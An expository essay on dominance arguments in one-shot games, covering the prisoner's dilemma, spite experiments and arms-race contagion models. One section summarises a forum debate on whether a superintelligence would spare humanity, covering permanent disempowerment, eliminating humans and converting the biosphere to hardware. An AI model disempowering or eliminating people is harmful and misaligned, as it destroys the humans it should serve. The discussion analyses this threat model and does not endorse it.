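# Dominance in One-Off Decisions as a Ground for Cooperation

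## One-off games, dominance and the case against cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, a list of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers showing how much each player wants each possible result. A one-shot game is played once, by players who expect no later dealings that depend on what they do now. Most explanations of cooperation rely on the parties meeting again. The narrower question of one-off cooperation is whether one party can have sufficient reason to leave another intact in a single decision, when nothing afterwards will reward restraint or punish the lack of it. One possible reason is that leaving the other party intact is dominant, meaning that it is the best action whatever the other side does and whatever the facts turn out to be.

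### States, payoffs and the two kinds of dominance

*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes at length the economist Ken Binmore, who describes a decision using three sets: the actions open to the chooser, the possible states of the world, and the final consequences. If the chooser takes action *a* when the state is *b*, a function *f* gives the consequence *c* = *f*(*a*, *b*). The state includes anything that affects the consequence but is outside the chooser's control, such as the weather or the other player's action.

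Payoffs need not be monetary or selfish. As Lehtinen notes, game theorists have long treated them as covering everything that may move a player, so they already include her concern for someone else's welfare. For some purposes only the order of the payoffs matters. For averages their size matters too, and Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, explains how John von Neumann fixed the scale. The worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 100, and the player is offered lottery tickets that give one or the other. If she prefers a date with Bob to a ticket until the ticket's chance of the best outcome passes 75%, the date is worth 75.

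Suppose a farmer must sow one of two seeds before knowing what the summer will bring.

| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 8 | 3 |
| Seed B | 6 | 2 |

Seed A strictly dominates seed B because it gives a better result in every possible case. The comparison is only between results in the same column. Seed B does better in a wet summer (6) than seed A does in a dry one (3), but this is irrelevant because the farmer does not choose the weather. The farmer does not need a forecast either. If *p* is the probability of a wet summer, seed A is ahead on average by 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is positive for every *p*.

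Now let the two seeds do equally well in a drought.

| | Wet summer | Dry summer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 8 | 3 |
| Seed B | 6 | 3 |

Seed A now weakly dominates seed B because it is never worse and is better in at least one case. Its average advantage has shrunk to 2*p*, so a farmer who is certain of a dry summer has no reason to prefer it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known use of dominance is an argument against cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied the game in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. A player receives T for defecting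 on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. The table below shows the payoffs when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the left column, the other player cooperates, and the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. In the right column, the other player defects, and the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better in both columns, so it is strictly dominant, and the other player can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

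Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0.

The argument uses very little information. Game theorists usually assume that the players are rational, know each other to be rational and know each other's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player needs to know only his own payoffs. He doesn't need to know how likely the other player is to cooperate. If that probability is *p*, defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* on average and cooperating is worth 3*p*, so defecting is better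 by 1 + *p*. Lehtinen makes the same calculation with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and finds that defecting is better by exactly 1 at every probability. Both calculations use the same *p* for the two actions, and so assume that the player's own choice doesn't affect how likely the other is to cooperate.

Whether an action is dominant also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose both players can walk away, and each gets 2 if either does. Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, but walking away is now the best reply to a defector, because it yields 2 instead of 1, so defection is no longer dominant. Showing that an action is dominant therefore requires a correct list of the alternatives.

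### The donation game

The donation game is a simpler version that makes the cost of cooperating explicit. Each player can give the other a benefit *b* at a personal cost *c*, where *b* > *c* > 0. Then T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*, P = 0 and S = −*c*. Whatever the other player does, giving leaves the giver worse off by *c*, so keeping is strictly dominant. Both players would still prefer mutual giving, where each gets *b* − *c*, to mutual keeping, where each gets nothing.

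*Game Theory* has an example of this form, in which each player either gives the other $2 from a pot or pockets $1. Here *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, with a dollar added to every payoff. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) has a less artificial case. Two charitable funds are each allocating their last $10,000, so neither can reward the other later. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, and each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 and the other town's at nothing. A fund that gives to the climate instead of its own streets loses 1 unit per dollar by its own values and gives the other fund 2. Each cleans its own streets and ends with 30,000 units, although each would have had 40,000 if both had given to the climate.

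### Binmore's point

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls this reasoning trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious, though many people feel that something must be wrong with it. In *Game Theory*, he defends it by explaining how the payoffs are assigned. If Alice would defect knowing that Bob had cooperated, we write a larger number for T than for R. If she would also defect knowing that he had defected, we write a larger number for P than for S. Someone might object that Alice is a loyal person who would never betray a partner she knew to be loyal. Binmore replies that in that case "she wouldn't be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma".

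Cooperating cannot be dominant in a prisoner's dilemma. That would require R to be at least as large as T, and in a prisoner's dilemma T is by definition larger than R.

Lehtinen accepts much of this but rejects Binmore's argument for it. Players choose only their own strategies, and the outcome also depends on what the other side does, so their choices cannot define their payoffs. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Mr Darcy may prefer a proposal that Elizabeth accepts to one that she refuses, but no choice of his could reveal this preference, because the decision to accept is hers. On this view, payoffs represent preferences rather than choices, so it is not a tautology that players defect. A player in a real prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate, by acting irrationally. This is a good objection to Binmore's theory of payoffs, but it does not change the order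 of the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, and Binmore's point about dominance depends only on that order.

The philosopher David Gauthier holds that rational players should aim at efficient outcomes, provided the other player is likely to cooperate too. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. Van Basshuysen (2017), in *Book review*, finds the theory inconsistent, because Gauthier requires it to pick out a single efficient equilibrium wherever efficient equilibria exist, and some symmetrical games have two, with no reason to prefer either. Even if Gauthier could repair this, his cooperator would still have to judge what the other player will probably do, which a player with a dominant action doesn't need to do.

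Laboratory results do not settle the dispute either. *Game Theory* reports that inexperienced subjects cooperate a little more than half the time, but only about 10% still do after ten trials or so. The payoffs in such experiments are nearly always money. According to van Basshuysen, Hausman warns that subjects may also value cooperating for its own sake, in which case they only appear to be choosing a dominated action.

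It therefore matters which real choices have other payoffs, and there is little agreement about this. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, count almost 16,000 articles about the game since 1960, and van Basshuysen reports their view that very few real phenomena have its structure. In the same volume, Douglas MacLean treats climate change as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because future generations cannot reciprocate, while Luc Bovens argues that the classic tragedies of the commons are a different game. Binmore himself, in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), thinks the one-shot dilemma is a very misleading model of human life, since a species that lived by it would not have evolved as social animals.

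Showing that a conflict is not a prisoner's dilemma is only a start. In the game of Chicken, two drivers meet in a street too narrow for both to pass at speed. Each does best to slow down if the other speeds, and to speed if the other slows down. Neither action is dominant, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

### Sparing as a form of cooperation

A preservation choice is a choice between leaving another party or resource intact and eliminating it permanently. A government that could wipe out a defeated rival faces this choice, as does a landowner who could cut down the last of an old forest. The forest is not a player, so the states in the landowner's decision are facts about the world, such as what the trees may later be worth. The states in the government's decision also include what the rival would do if it survived.

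Sparing someone is cooperation in a limited sense. On one reading of the prisoner's dilemma described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cooperative move benefits the other player no matter what that player does, and the selfish move benefits the one who makes it. Sparing someone benefits the other party in this way if that party is better off existing. In the donation game, the cooperator makes a sacrifice by definition, but a party that spares a rival may or may not make one. It may give up land or safety, or it may save the expense of a war and keep a trading partner.

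If sparing were dominant, the chooser would have an unusually robust reason to spare. It would not have to trust the other side, know what it wants or estimate how likely an attack is. It would also not have to expect any future dealings. The folk theorem, the standard result on how patient players can sustain cooperation, applies to repeated games, and reputation works only if someone who matters later will learn what the chooser did. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that some games are not repeated, such as nuclear war, which is "fought only once". Dominance would be a reason to spare even in those games.

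### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments for preserving often conflate three claims: that it is dominant, that it has the higher expected value, and that it is part of some equilibrium. A single set of payoffs for the chooser is enough to show that these claims differ.

| | Other side preserves | Other side eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 4 | 0 |
| Eliminate | 2 | 1 |

Preserving is not dominant, because when the other side eliminates (the right-hand column), eliminating yields 1 and preserving yields 0. Which choice has the higher expected value depends on the probability *p* assigned to the other side preserving. Preserving has an expected value of 4*p* and eliminating 1 + *p*, so preserving is better only when *p* is above one third.

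Whether preserving is part of an equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs, which the table omits. If they mirror the chooser's, mutual preservation is an equilibrium, since either side's payoff would fall from 4 to 2 if it alone switched. Mutual elimination is also an equilibrium. If the other side instead has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with eliminating as defection, then eliminating is strictly dominant for it. A chooser who knows this will eliminate too, so mutual elimination becomes the only equilibrium, although the chooser's own payoffs have not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game of this kind a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because the reasoning works only if players know each other's payoffs and rationality. A chooser who lacked that knowledge and put *p* at one half would still calculate that preserving had the higher expected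 value.

Strict dominance implies the other two claims. If preserving is strictly dominant, it has the higher expected value at every *p*, provided *p* is the same for both actions. The chooser also preserves in every equilibrium. Weak dominance guarantees less. If the 1 in the table is changed to 0 for both sides, preserving is only weakly dominant, and mutual elimination is an equilibrium because neither side gains by switching alone.

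The claims also require different evidence. Evidence that the other side is probably harmless bears on expected value, and evidence that two armed parties could settle into leaving each other in peace bears on equilibrium. Establishing dominance requires checking every state, including those in which the other side is about to attack. If eliminating the other side gives a better outcome in even one state, however improbable, the claim is false.

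## What the payoffs must be for preserving to be dominant

The choice to preserve is easiest to analyse when the other party cannot strike back, as when a landowner decides whether to keep an old forest or a government decides what to do with a rival it has completely disarmed. The possible states of the world then differ only in how useful the other party turns out to be and how many resources it takes to keep or eliminate it.

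### The condition, state by state

For each state *s*, let *v*(*s*) be what the surviving party is worth to the chooser. Let *k*(*s*) be the cost of keeping it, including what the chooser could have gained from the space and materials it uses, and let *e*(*s*) be the cost of eliminating it. Preserving yields *v*(*s*) − *k*(*s*) and eliminating yields −*e*(*s*). Preserving is therefore strictly dominant if and only if

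*v*(*s*) − *k*(*s*) > −*e*(*s*) in every state *s*.

A large surplus in one state cannot make up for a small shortfall in another, so the only state that needs checking is the one where preserving does worst relative to eliminating.

Suppose a forest costs 2 to keep and 3 to fell, and its timber is worthless. The forest may contain a drug worth 50, attract visitors who bring in 6, or be of no use.

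| | Contains a drug | Attracts visitors | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 48 | 4 | −2 |
| Eliminate | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Preserving is strictly dominant here, because keeping even a useless forest costs less than felling it. If a new machine lowers the cost of felling to 1, eliminating yields −1 in every column. Preserving still yields −2 in the last column, so preserving is no longer dominant. The possible drug does not change either result.

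This example also shows that if the other party might turn out to be worth nothing to a purely self-interested chooser, preserving it can be strictly dominant only if eliminating it would then burden the chooser more than keeping it would.

### Why a low cost is not enough

One argument for sparing another party is that doing so uses almost no resources. To see how much this establishes, suppose that eliminating the party uses no resources, that keeping it uses 0.001 units, and that it will turn out to be worth either 10 units or nothing.

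| | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | 9.999 | −0.001 |
| Eliminate | 0 | 0 |

If the party proves useless, eliminating it is better by 0.001, which is enough to stop preserving from being dominant. Preserving may still be a much better bet. If *p* is the probability that the party is useful, preserving has an expected value of 10*p* − 0.001, so eliminating looks better only if the chooser is more than 99.99% sure that the party is useless.

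Lowering the upkeep strengthens the expected-value case for preserving but does not make preserving dominant. With an upkeep of 0.000001, the critical probability falls to one in ten million, but eliminating is still better if the party is useless. Preserving becomes weakly dominant only when the upkeep is exactly zero, because the two actions then tie in the right-hand column.

Whether upkeep is low enough for preserving to be strictly dominant also depends on how much effort it takes to eliminate the party. If that effort were worth 0.002, an upkeep of 0.001 would be low enough. If eliminating the party took no effort, no positive upkeep would be low enough.

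### Concern for the other party

Now suppose the chooser also cares about the other party. Let *b* be that party's benefit from surviving, and α the weight the chooser gives to its welfare. Let *c* be her net loss from preserving, which is *k* − *v* − *e* in the earlier notation. Her payoff from preserving minus her payoff from eliminating is then α*b* − *c*, so preserving is strictly dominant if α*b* is greater than *c* in every state.

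Suppose survival is worth *b* = 100 to the other party, the chooser gives that party's welfare a weight of 0.01, and preserving it reduces her own payoff by *c* = 0.5. Her concern adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the payoff of preserving, so preserving is better for her by 0.5. If *b* and *c* are the same in every state, preserving is strictly dominant, as it would be at any weight above 0.005.

If *b* or *c* varies, the same concern may be too weak in some states. The table keeps α at 0.01.

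| State | *b* | *c* | α*b* − *c* | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | more than 0.005 |
| Survivor's life is poor | 40 | 0.5 | −0.1 | more than 0.0125 |
| Its land proves valuable | 100 | 1.2 | −0.2 | more than 0.012 |

Preserving is not dominant for this chooser. For it to be dominant, α would have to exceed 0.0125, the largest of the three ratios of *c* to *b*. A low cost therefore matters once the chooser has some concern, because it reduces the amount of concern required. At a cost of 0.001 and a benefit of 100, a weight of just over 0.00001 would be enough. With no concern, α*b* is zero and the payoffs are those in the table above.

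The size of α depends on the scale on which *b* is measured. If we double every figure for the other party's welfare and halve α, the chooser's preferences stay the same. Calling a weight of 0.01 "slight" therefore assumes some way of comparing one party's gains with another's.

The same calculation applies to the prisoner's dilemma with monetary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose a player values the other's money at α times her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 + 3α and defecting yields 5, so cooperating is better only if α is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5α and defecting yields 1 + α, so cooperating is better if α is above one quarter. Cooperating is therefore dominant only if α is above two thirds, and then, as Binmore would insist, the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If α is between one quarter and two thirds, neither action is dominant.

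### Would a superintelligence spare humans because it is cheap?

A debate about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) on the online forum LessWrong depends on this relation between concern for others and the resources needed to preserve them. The opening post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that if AI development continues on its present course, humans will probably survive but permanently lose all but a tiny share of the universe's resources. An AI with an overwhelming advantage would have nothing to fear from humans, and looking after them would take only a little of its matter and computing power.

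According to the post, such an AI would also have no practical use for humans, so *v* is zero in every state. The upkeep *k* is small but positive, and for an overwhelmingly powerful AI the cost of eliminating, *e*, might be smaller still. If *e* is less than *k* and the AI has no concern for humans, eliminating them is strictly dominant. Low cost alone would therefore support the opposite of the post's conclusion.

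The post avoids this by assuming that the AIs would give human welfare "at least a slight endorsement". It suggests that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt to instil human values, might produce this slight concern. It compares the AIs' position to that of humans who could save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most humans would presumably not let the octopuses die out if saving them took trivial resources and was completely safe. One commenter doubted that slight concern would be enough, since an impatient superintelligence might prefer to convert the biosphere into computing hardware at once. The reply accepted the underlying point: "Minimal alignment is indeed a necessary premise".

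The commenter's example is a state in which *c* is much larger than usual. Earth's land and energy might be a trivial fraction of what an AI would eventually control but still be valuable to it early on, when they could speed up its expansion. A concern strong enough to outweigh the eventual loss from preserving might not outweigh the early loss.

The reply also mentioned that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could, instead of preserving or eliminating humanity, let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. If it cared about the future of humanity rather than the people now alive, this might give it most of what it valued while using fewer resources. Preserving living humans could then be better in every state than permanently eliminating humanity and still not be the dominant choice.

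Another commenter repeated an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Suppose a superintelligence surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap wide enough to light the Earth would mean giving up about as small a share of its energy as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires do not hand you a couple of dollars. The commenter argued that an agent must want something enough to act on it, and that humans have a poor record here, as with indigenous peoples and the species they did not care enough about to save.

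There were two objections to the analogy in the replies. The first was that people do spend some money on endangered species and historical relics, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would keep humans alive. The second was that billionaires face too many worthy claims to pay them all, whereas humanity as a whole is a single conspicuous case that an AI would have the resources to preserve. The commenter accepted the point about endangered species but added that humans would not get to choose what their continued existence would be like. The arguments on both sides mostly concern the probable sizes of α and *c*. They may make survival more or less likely, but nobody shows that α*b* would exceed *c* in every state, as dominance requires.

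### Spite

Concern can also be negative, as when a spiteful chooser counts the other party's loss as a gain (α < 0). Suppose eliminating lowers the chooser's own payoff by 0.5, preserving leaves it unchanged, and survival is again worth 100 to the other party. Then *c* is −0.5, and a self-interested chooser finds preserving better by 0.5 in every state. For a spiteful chooser with α = −0.01, the advantage of preserving is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so eliminating is better even though it lowers her own payoff.

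The economists Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, propose a more detailed payoff function for people who can destroy each other's money. It starts with the money a player has left and adds four further terms:

- how the player feels about the difference between the two players' earnings
- a fixed pleasure in the act of destroying
- a pleasure that grows with the damage done
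- a response to harm that the other player has done or may do

A negative α represents pleasure that grows with the damage. The pleasure in the act itself is fixed, so it could lead someone to destroy even when the victim loses very little. If the victim cannot do any harm and the players do not compare their earnings, sparing is dominant only if the cost of destroying exceeds the two pleasures combined in every state.

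### When contributing to a public good pays

Spite is easiest to detect when cooperating earns a player the most money. Saijo and Nakamura (1995) set up such a case in *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*. *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (Saijo, Shen and colleagues, 2007) describes the design and reports a repeat of the experiment in China. Seven people each receive 10 units of money and decide how many to keep and how many to invest in a common project. Each unit invested pays *m* units to each of the seven. They make this decision ten times with *m* = 0.7 and ten times with *m* = 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

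At the lower return, an investor gets back 0.7 for each unit she invests, so in any single period investing nothing is dominant in money. At the higher return, she gets back 1.43, so each unit she withholds costs her 0.43 whatever the others do, and investing everything is dominant in money.

Withholding a unit also costs each of the other six players 1.43. The player who withholds therefore earns 0.43 less than if she had invested, but gains a full unit relative to each of the others. A player who cares only about finishing ahead of the others should invest nothing at either return. Saijo and Nakamura call this conflict between earning more and ranking higher the spite dilemma. The others lose about 8.57 between them for every 0.43 the player gives up, so even a little spite can reverse her choice. She will withhold if she values each unit of their losses at more than 0.05 of a unit of her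 own money.

At the higher return, the Japanese subjects at the University of Tsukuba in 1991 would have earned most by investing all 10 units of their money, but many units went uninvested. Saijo and colleagues found, at the 5% significance level, that average investment was below 7.7 units in sessions that began with the low return and below 6.1 in sessions that began with the high one. On average, then, subjects withheld more than 23% of their money in the first group of sessions and more than 39% in the second.

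Some of this may have been error. Any mistake looks like spite at the high return, where the best choice is to invest all 10 units, and like generosity at the low return, where the best choice is to invest nothing. Saijo and Nakamura found that the shortfall at the high return was at least as large as the excess at the low return. This counts against error as the whole explanation, because a mistake loses the player more at the high return (0.43 per unit, against 0.3) and should, if anything, be rarer there.

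It is less clear how widespread such spite is. The Chinese experiment used 56 undergraduates at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in eight groups of seven. They invested more than the Japanese at both returns, and at the high return the corresponding limits were 9.3 and 7.7. In a questionnaire afterwards, more than half showed that they had noticed the spite dilemma, but said they had wanted to earn as much as possible. Saijo and colleagues also cite a Canadian experiment with the same design that found no spite. Brandts's *How Universal is Behavior?* reports on a single design used in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the USA, where the differences between countries were minor, according to Saijo and colleagues. The Japanese result is therefore weak evidence about national character, but better evidence that some people will give up money to keep others from getting more of it.

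### Paying to destroy

Withholding a contribution is a mild way to hurt someone. *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) introduced the joy-of-destruction game, which lets players destroy each other's money directly. Forty undergraduates at Tilburg University, in fixed, anonymous pairs, earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, both members of a pair chose how much of the other's earnings to destroy, up to 80 cents.

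In the open version, players could see exactly what their partners had done, and they destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions over ten rounds. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed between nothing and €1.60, so a victim usually could not tell how much of the loss the partner had caused. Players destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions over eight rounds of this version. Players who had earned little were no more destructive than the others, which makes envy an unlikely explanation.

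Sparing was not strictly dominant in money in this experiment, because destroying was free. A player who cared only about her own earnings in a given round would have been indifferent, so the slightest spite or kindness would have decided her choice. The results therefore show how often spite prevailed, but not how much anyone would pay to act on it. The decision was also not one-off. Players in the open version had reason to fear retaliation in the next round, and destruction rose sharply in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible.

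Abbink and Herrmann (2009) removed both complications in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*. In their one-shot game, the players start with equal amounts and must pay to destroy each other's money. According to Jeon and Mago, the damage was five times the cost. Suppose each player has 10 and can pay 1 to destroy 5 of the other's.

| | Partner spares | Partner destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Spare | 10 | 5 |
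| Destroy | 9 | 4 |

Sparing is strictly dominant when payoffs are measured in money. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, which uses a similar game, describes leaving the partner's money alone as the Nash equilibrium. This is correct, but strict dominance is a stronger property, because it means that sparing leaves a player with more money whatever the partner does.

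Nevertheless, 10% of Abbink and Herrmann's subjects destroyed their partner's money when the partner would know of it, and 25.8% did when there was a chance that the partner would lose the money anyway. For destroying to be worthwhile, a player who cared only about the partner's loss would need to value each unit of that loss at more than a fifth of a unit of her own money. This motive makes the rise hard to explain, because destroying money that might have vanished anyway does less damage on average for the same price. Abbink and Herrmann attribute the rise to a lower moral cost, which suggests that people also attach a payoff to how their action looks to others or to themselves.

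Among the destroyers, 56.3% in the hidden version and 85.7% in the open one expected their partners to destroy too. This expectation gave them no monetary reason to do the same, because the players chose simultaneously and destroying the partner's money did nothing to protect their own. The expectation could matter only if they wanted to get even. If hurting a partner who hurts her is worth 2 to a player, the 4 in the bottom right of the table becomes a 6. Destroying is then her best reply to a destroyer, so sparing is no longer dominant for her.

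Experiments in which the victim is powerless exclude this motive, and they are closest to the preservation choice considered here. Jeon and Mago review four of them, and in each, most players spared the powerless stranger. The share of players who destroyed was 0% and 4% in two of the experiments, and 11% and 15.5% in the other two. The 11% comes from an online experiment with American participants in which destroying was free.

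### Money is not the payoff

Sparing is strictly dominant in Abbink and Herrmann's game when payoffs are measured in money. It was not dominant in the payoffs that mattered to a subject who understood the game and deliberately destroyed. Hausman's warning about subjects who value cooperating is the same point in reverse. So even if a chooser would be richer or safer in every state by sparing another party, sparing is dominant only if she has no spite strong enough to outweigh the difference.

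Inferring her preferences from her choice isn't safe either, because she may have been confused or bored. But some evidence suggests that destroyers respond to incentives as people with real preferences would. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in which hurting others brought no monetary gain. Subjects destroyed money at 30% of their opportunities overall, and at 34% in joy-of-destruction games. In joy-of-destruction games and the closely related money-burning games, subjects destroyed money less often when doing so cost them something. These averages don't measure the proportion of spiteful people in the population, because researchers designed many of the experiments to bring out destructive behaviour.

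Other findings suggest that the weight people give to a stranger's losses can change with the situation. Jeon and Mago report that subjects destroyed less when they had something else to do, which points to boredom as one cause. They also describe an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond in which 22% of subjects destroyed money. None did when subjects hugged before playing, though hugging didn't increase anyone's earnings.

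## When the other side can strike first

A forest or a rival that has lost all its weapons cannot fight back. Now suppose that each of two sides can eliminate the other, and each must decide whether to hold or strike without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the row player's payoffs, and the other side's mirror them.

| | Other holds | Other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | 3 | 1 |

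Both sides like peace best, but holding is not dominant, because striking is better if the other side strikes. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds, holding is worth 4*p* on average and striking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, so holding is best only if *p* is at least one half. Mutual holding and mutual striking are both Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone.

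The more a side gains by striking when the other side holds, the more confident it must be that the other will hold before it does so itself. If that payoff rises from 3 to 3.5, *p* must be at least two thirds for holding to be the better choice, and at 3.9 it must be at least 91%. If the payoff rises to 5, striking is better by 1 at every *p*, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

If the other side loses its power to strike, the right-hand column disappears. Holding then yields 4 and striking 3, so holding is strictly dominant. A smaller change has the same effect. If the other side keeps its weapons but the row player builds shelters good enough to raise the payoff of holding against a striker from 0 to 2, holding is better in both columns. The other side can still do harm, but striking it no longer protects the row player.

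In prisoner's dilemma notation, where holding counts as cooperation, holding is strictly dominant when R > T and S > P. The stag hunt meets only the first condition, Chicken meets only the second, and the prisoner's dilemma meets neither.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described how two sides in a stag hunt might end up fighting. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes his example from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to shoot. Each further guess about the other's fears gives both men another reason to fire. Schelling called this the reciprocal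 fear of surprise attack.

Schelling also built a formal model, which, according to Baliga and Sjöström, begins with false alarms. If each side might attack by mistake, each has slightly more reason to attack on purpose, and this makes the other side more nervous.

With the payoffs in the table, a small risk of a mistake would not start this process. If the other side strikes by accident one time in a hundred and otherwise holds, *p* is 0.99, far above one half. The fear can grow only if a 1% risk is enough to change some side's decision. It would be enough for a side that gets 3.99 for striking a holder, because that side needs *p* to be just over 99% to hold. If such sides might exist, the risk of a strike is higher than 1%, which may change the decision of a side that gets 3.95.

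### How a small chance of an aggressor spreads

Baliga and Sjöström turn this idea into a model of an arms race. Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs *c*. If only one government builds, it gains μ from having the better arsenal, and the other loses *d*.

| | Other builds | Other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| Do not build | −*d* | 0 |

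Each government knows its own *c*, which may include political and moral drawbacks as well as money, but knows only how likely each value of the other's *c* is. The highest possible *c* is below *d*, so building is always the best reply to building. If *c* is less than μ, building is also the best reply to restraint, and is therefore dominant. A government with a *c* above μ prefers that neither side build, and its own payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

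Let *q* be the probability that the other government builds. Building is worthwhile for any government whose cost *c* is below (1 − *q*)μ + *qd*. Suppose that *d* is 10, μ is 0.08, and *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Building is dominant only for the 1% of governments whose cost is below 0.08.

Since that 1% will certainly build, *q* is at least 0.01. Building is then worthwhile at any cost below 0.99 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.18, and 2.2% of governments have costs that low. So *q* is at least 0.022, which raises the limit to about 0.30, and 3.8% of governments want to build. The share of governments that build reaches 40% by the tenth step and 100% by the fourteenth. Even a government with a cost of 7 builds, although it doesn't want to attack anyone and its opponent probably doesn't either.

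Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this result. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of governments whose cost is *c* or lower. Their multiplier condition is

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible *c*.

The condition ensures that if every government with a lower cost builds, the next one will want to build too. When it holds and μ is above zero, however small, the only equilibrium is for every government to build.

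The condition can easily fail. Suppose that 1% of governments again have costs below 0.08, but almost all the others have costs above 5. The first step raises the limit to 0.18 as before, but hardly any governments have costs between 0.08 and 0.18, so almost no additional governments want to build and the process stops. Both examples have the same share of dangerous governments, but this one has too few moderately dangerous ones to spread the fear to the rest.

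The uncertainty must also be mutual. Baliga and Sjöström show that the contagion cannot occur if everyone knows one government's preferences. Real governments also may not reason through fourteen steps, or agree on the distribution of costs the reasoning starts from. The model therefore proves that a small chance of meeting an aggressor can make peaceful parties arm, but not that it usually will.

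In a later model, Baliga and Sjöström add a "dominant strategy dove", who chooses peace whatever she expects the other side to do. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2017), they also find that fear makes players who dislike risk more aggressive when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression becomes less aggressive, as in Chicken.

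### When talk helps

Before deciding whether to build, the governments could exchange messages. These messages would bind nobody, and lying would carry no direct penalty, so neither side has an obvious reason to believe the other. Every government, however aggressive, wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the more aggressive governments called themselves hawks and the rest called themselves doves, everyone would still build.

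They find a more complicated arrangement that works. It divides governments into three groups by cost:

- Very tough governments have the lowest costs. They include all those for which building is dominant.
- Fairly tough governments have slightly higher costs and want above all to match what the other side does.
- Normal governments have the highest costs. When μ is small, they are by far the largest group.

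Fairly tough governments say they are hawks, and normal and very tough governments say they are doves. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds, because each now knows that the other is willing to hold if it holds too. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", normal governments hold and very tough ones build.

A very tough government says "dove" because most opponents are normal and won't arm against a government that says it. A normal government also says "dove", because saying "hawk" would start an arms race with most of its opponents. A fairly tough government says "hawk", accepting more arms races in return for always knowing what the other side will do.

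The messages prevent the contagion because the fairly tough governments, whose fear would have spread to the normal ones, identify themselves as hawks. After two dovish messages, a normal government therefore knows that its opponent is either normal or very tough. As μ approaches zero, so does the probability that anyone builds.

Talk makes the other side likely enough to hold that a normal government finds the risk of holding worth taking. Holding is still not dominant, though, and sometimes the other side arms anyway. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that prevents some arms races must also let aggressors sometimes arm against peaceful opponents. They cite the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of Britain's and which Hitler did not intend to respect. Talk can fail even between peaceful governments. The same game has an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the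 messages and build, and another in which talk preserves peace only about half the time when μ is very small.

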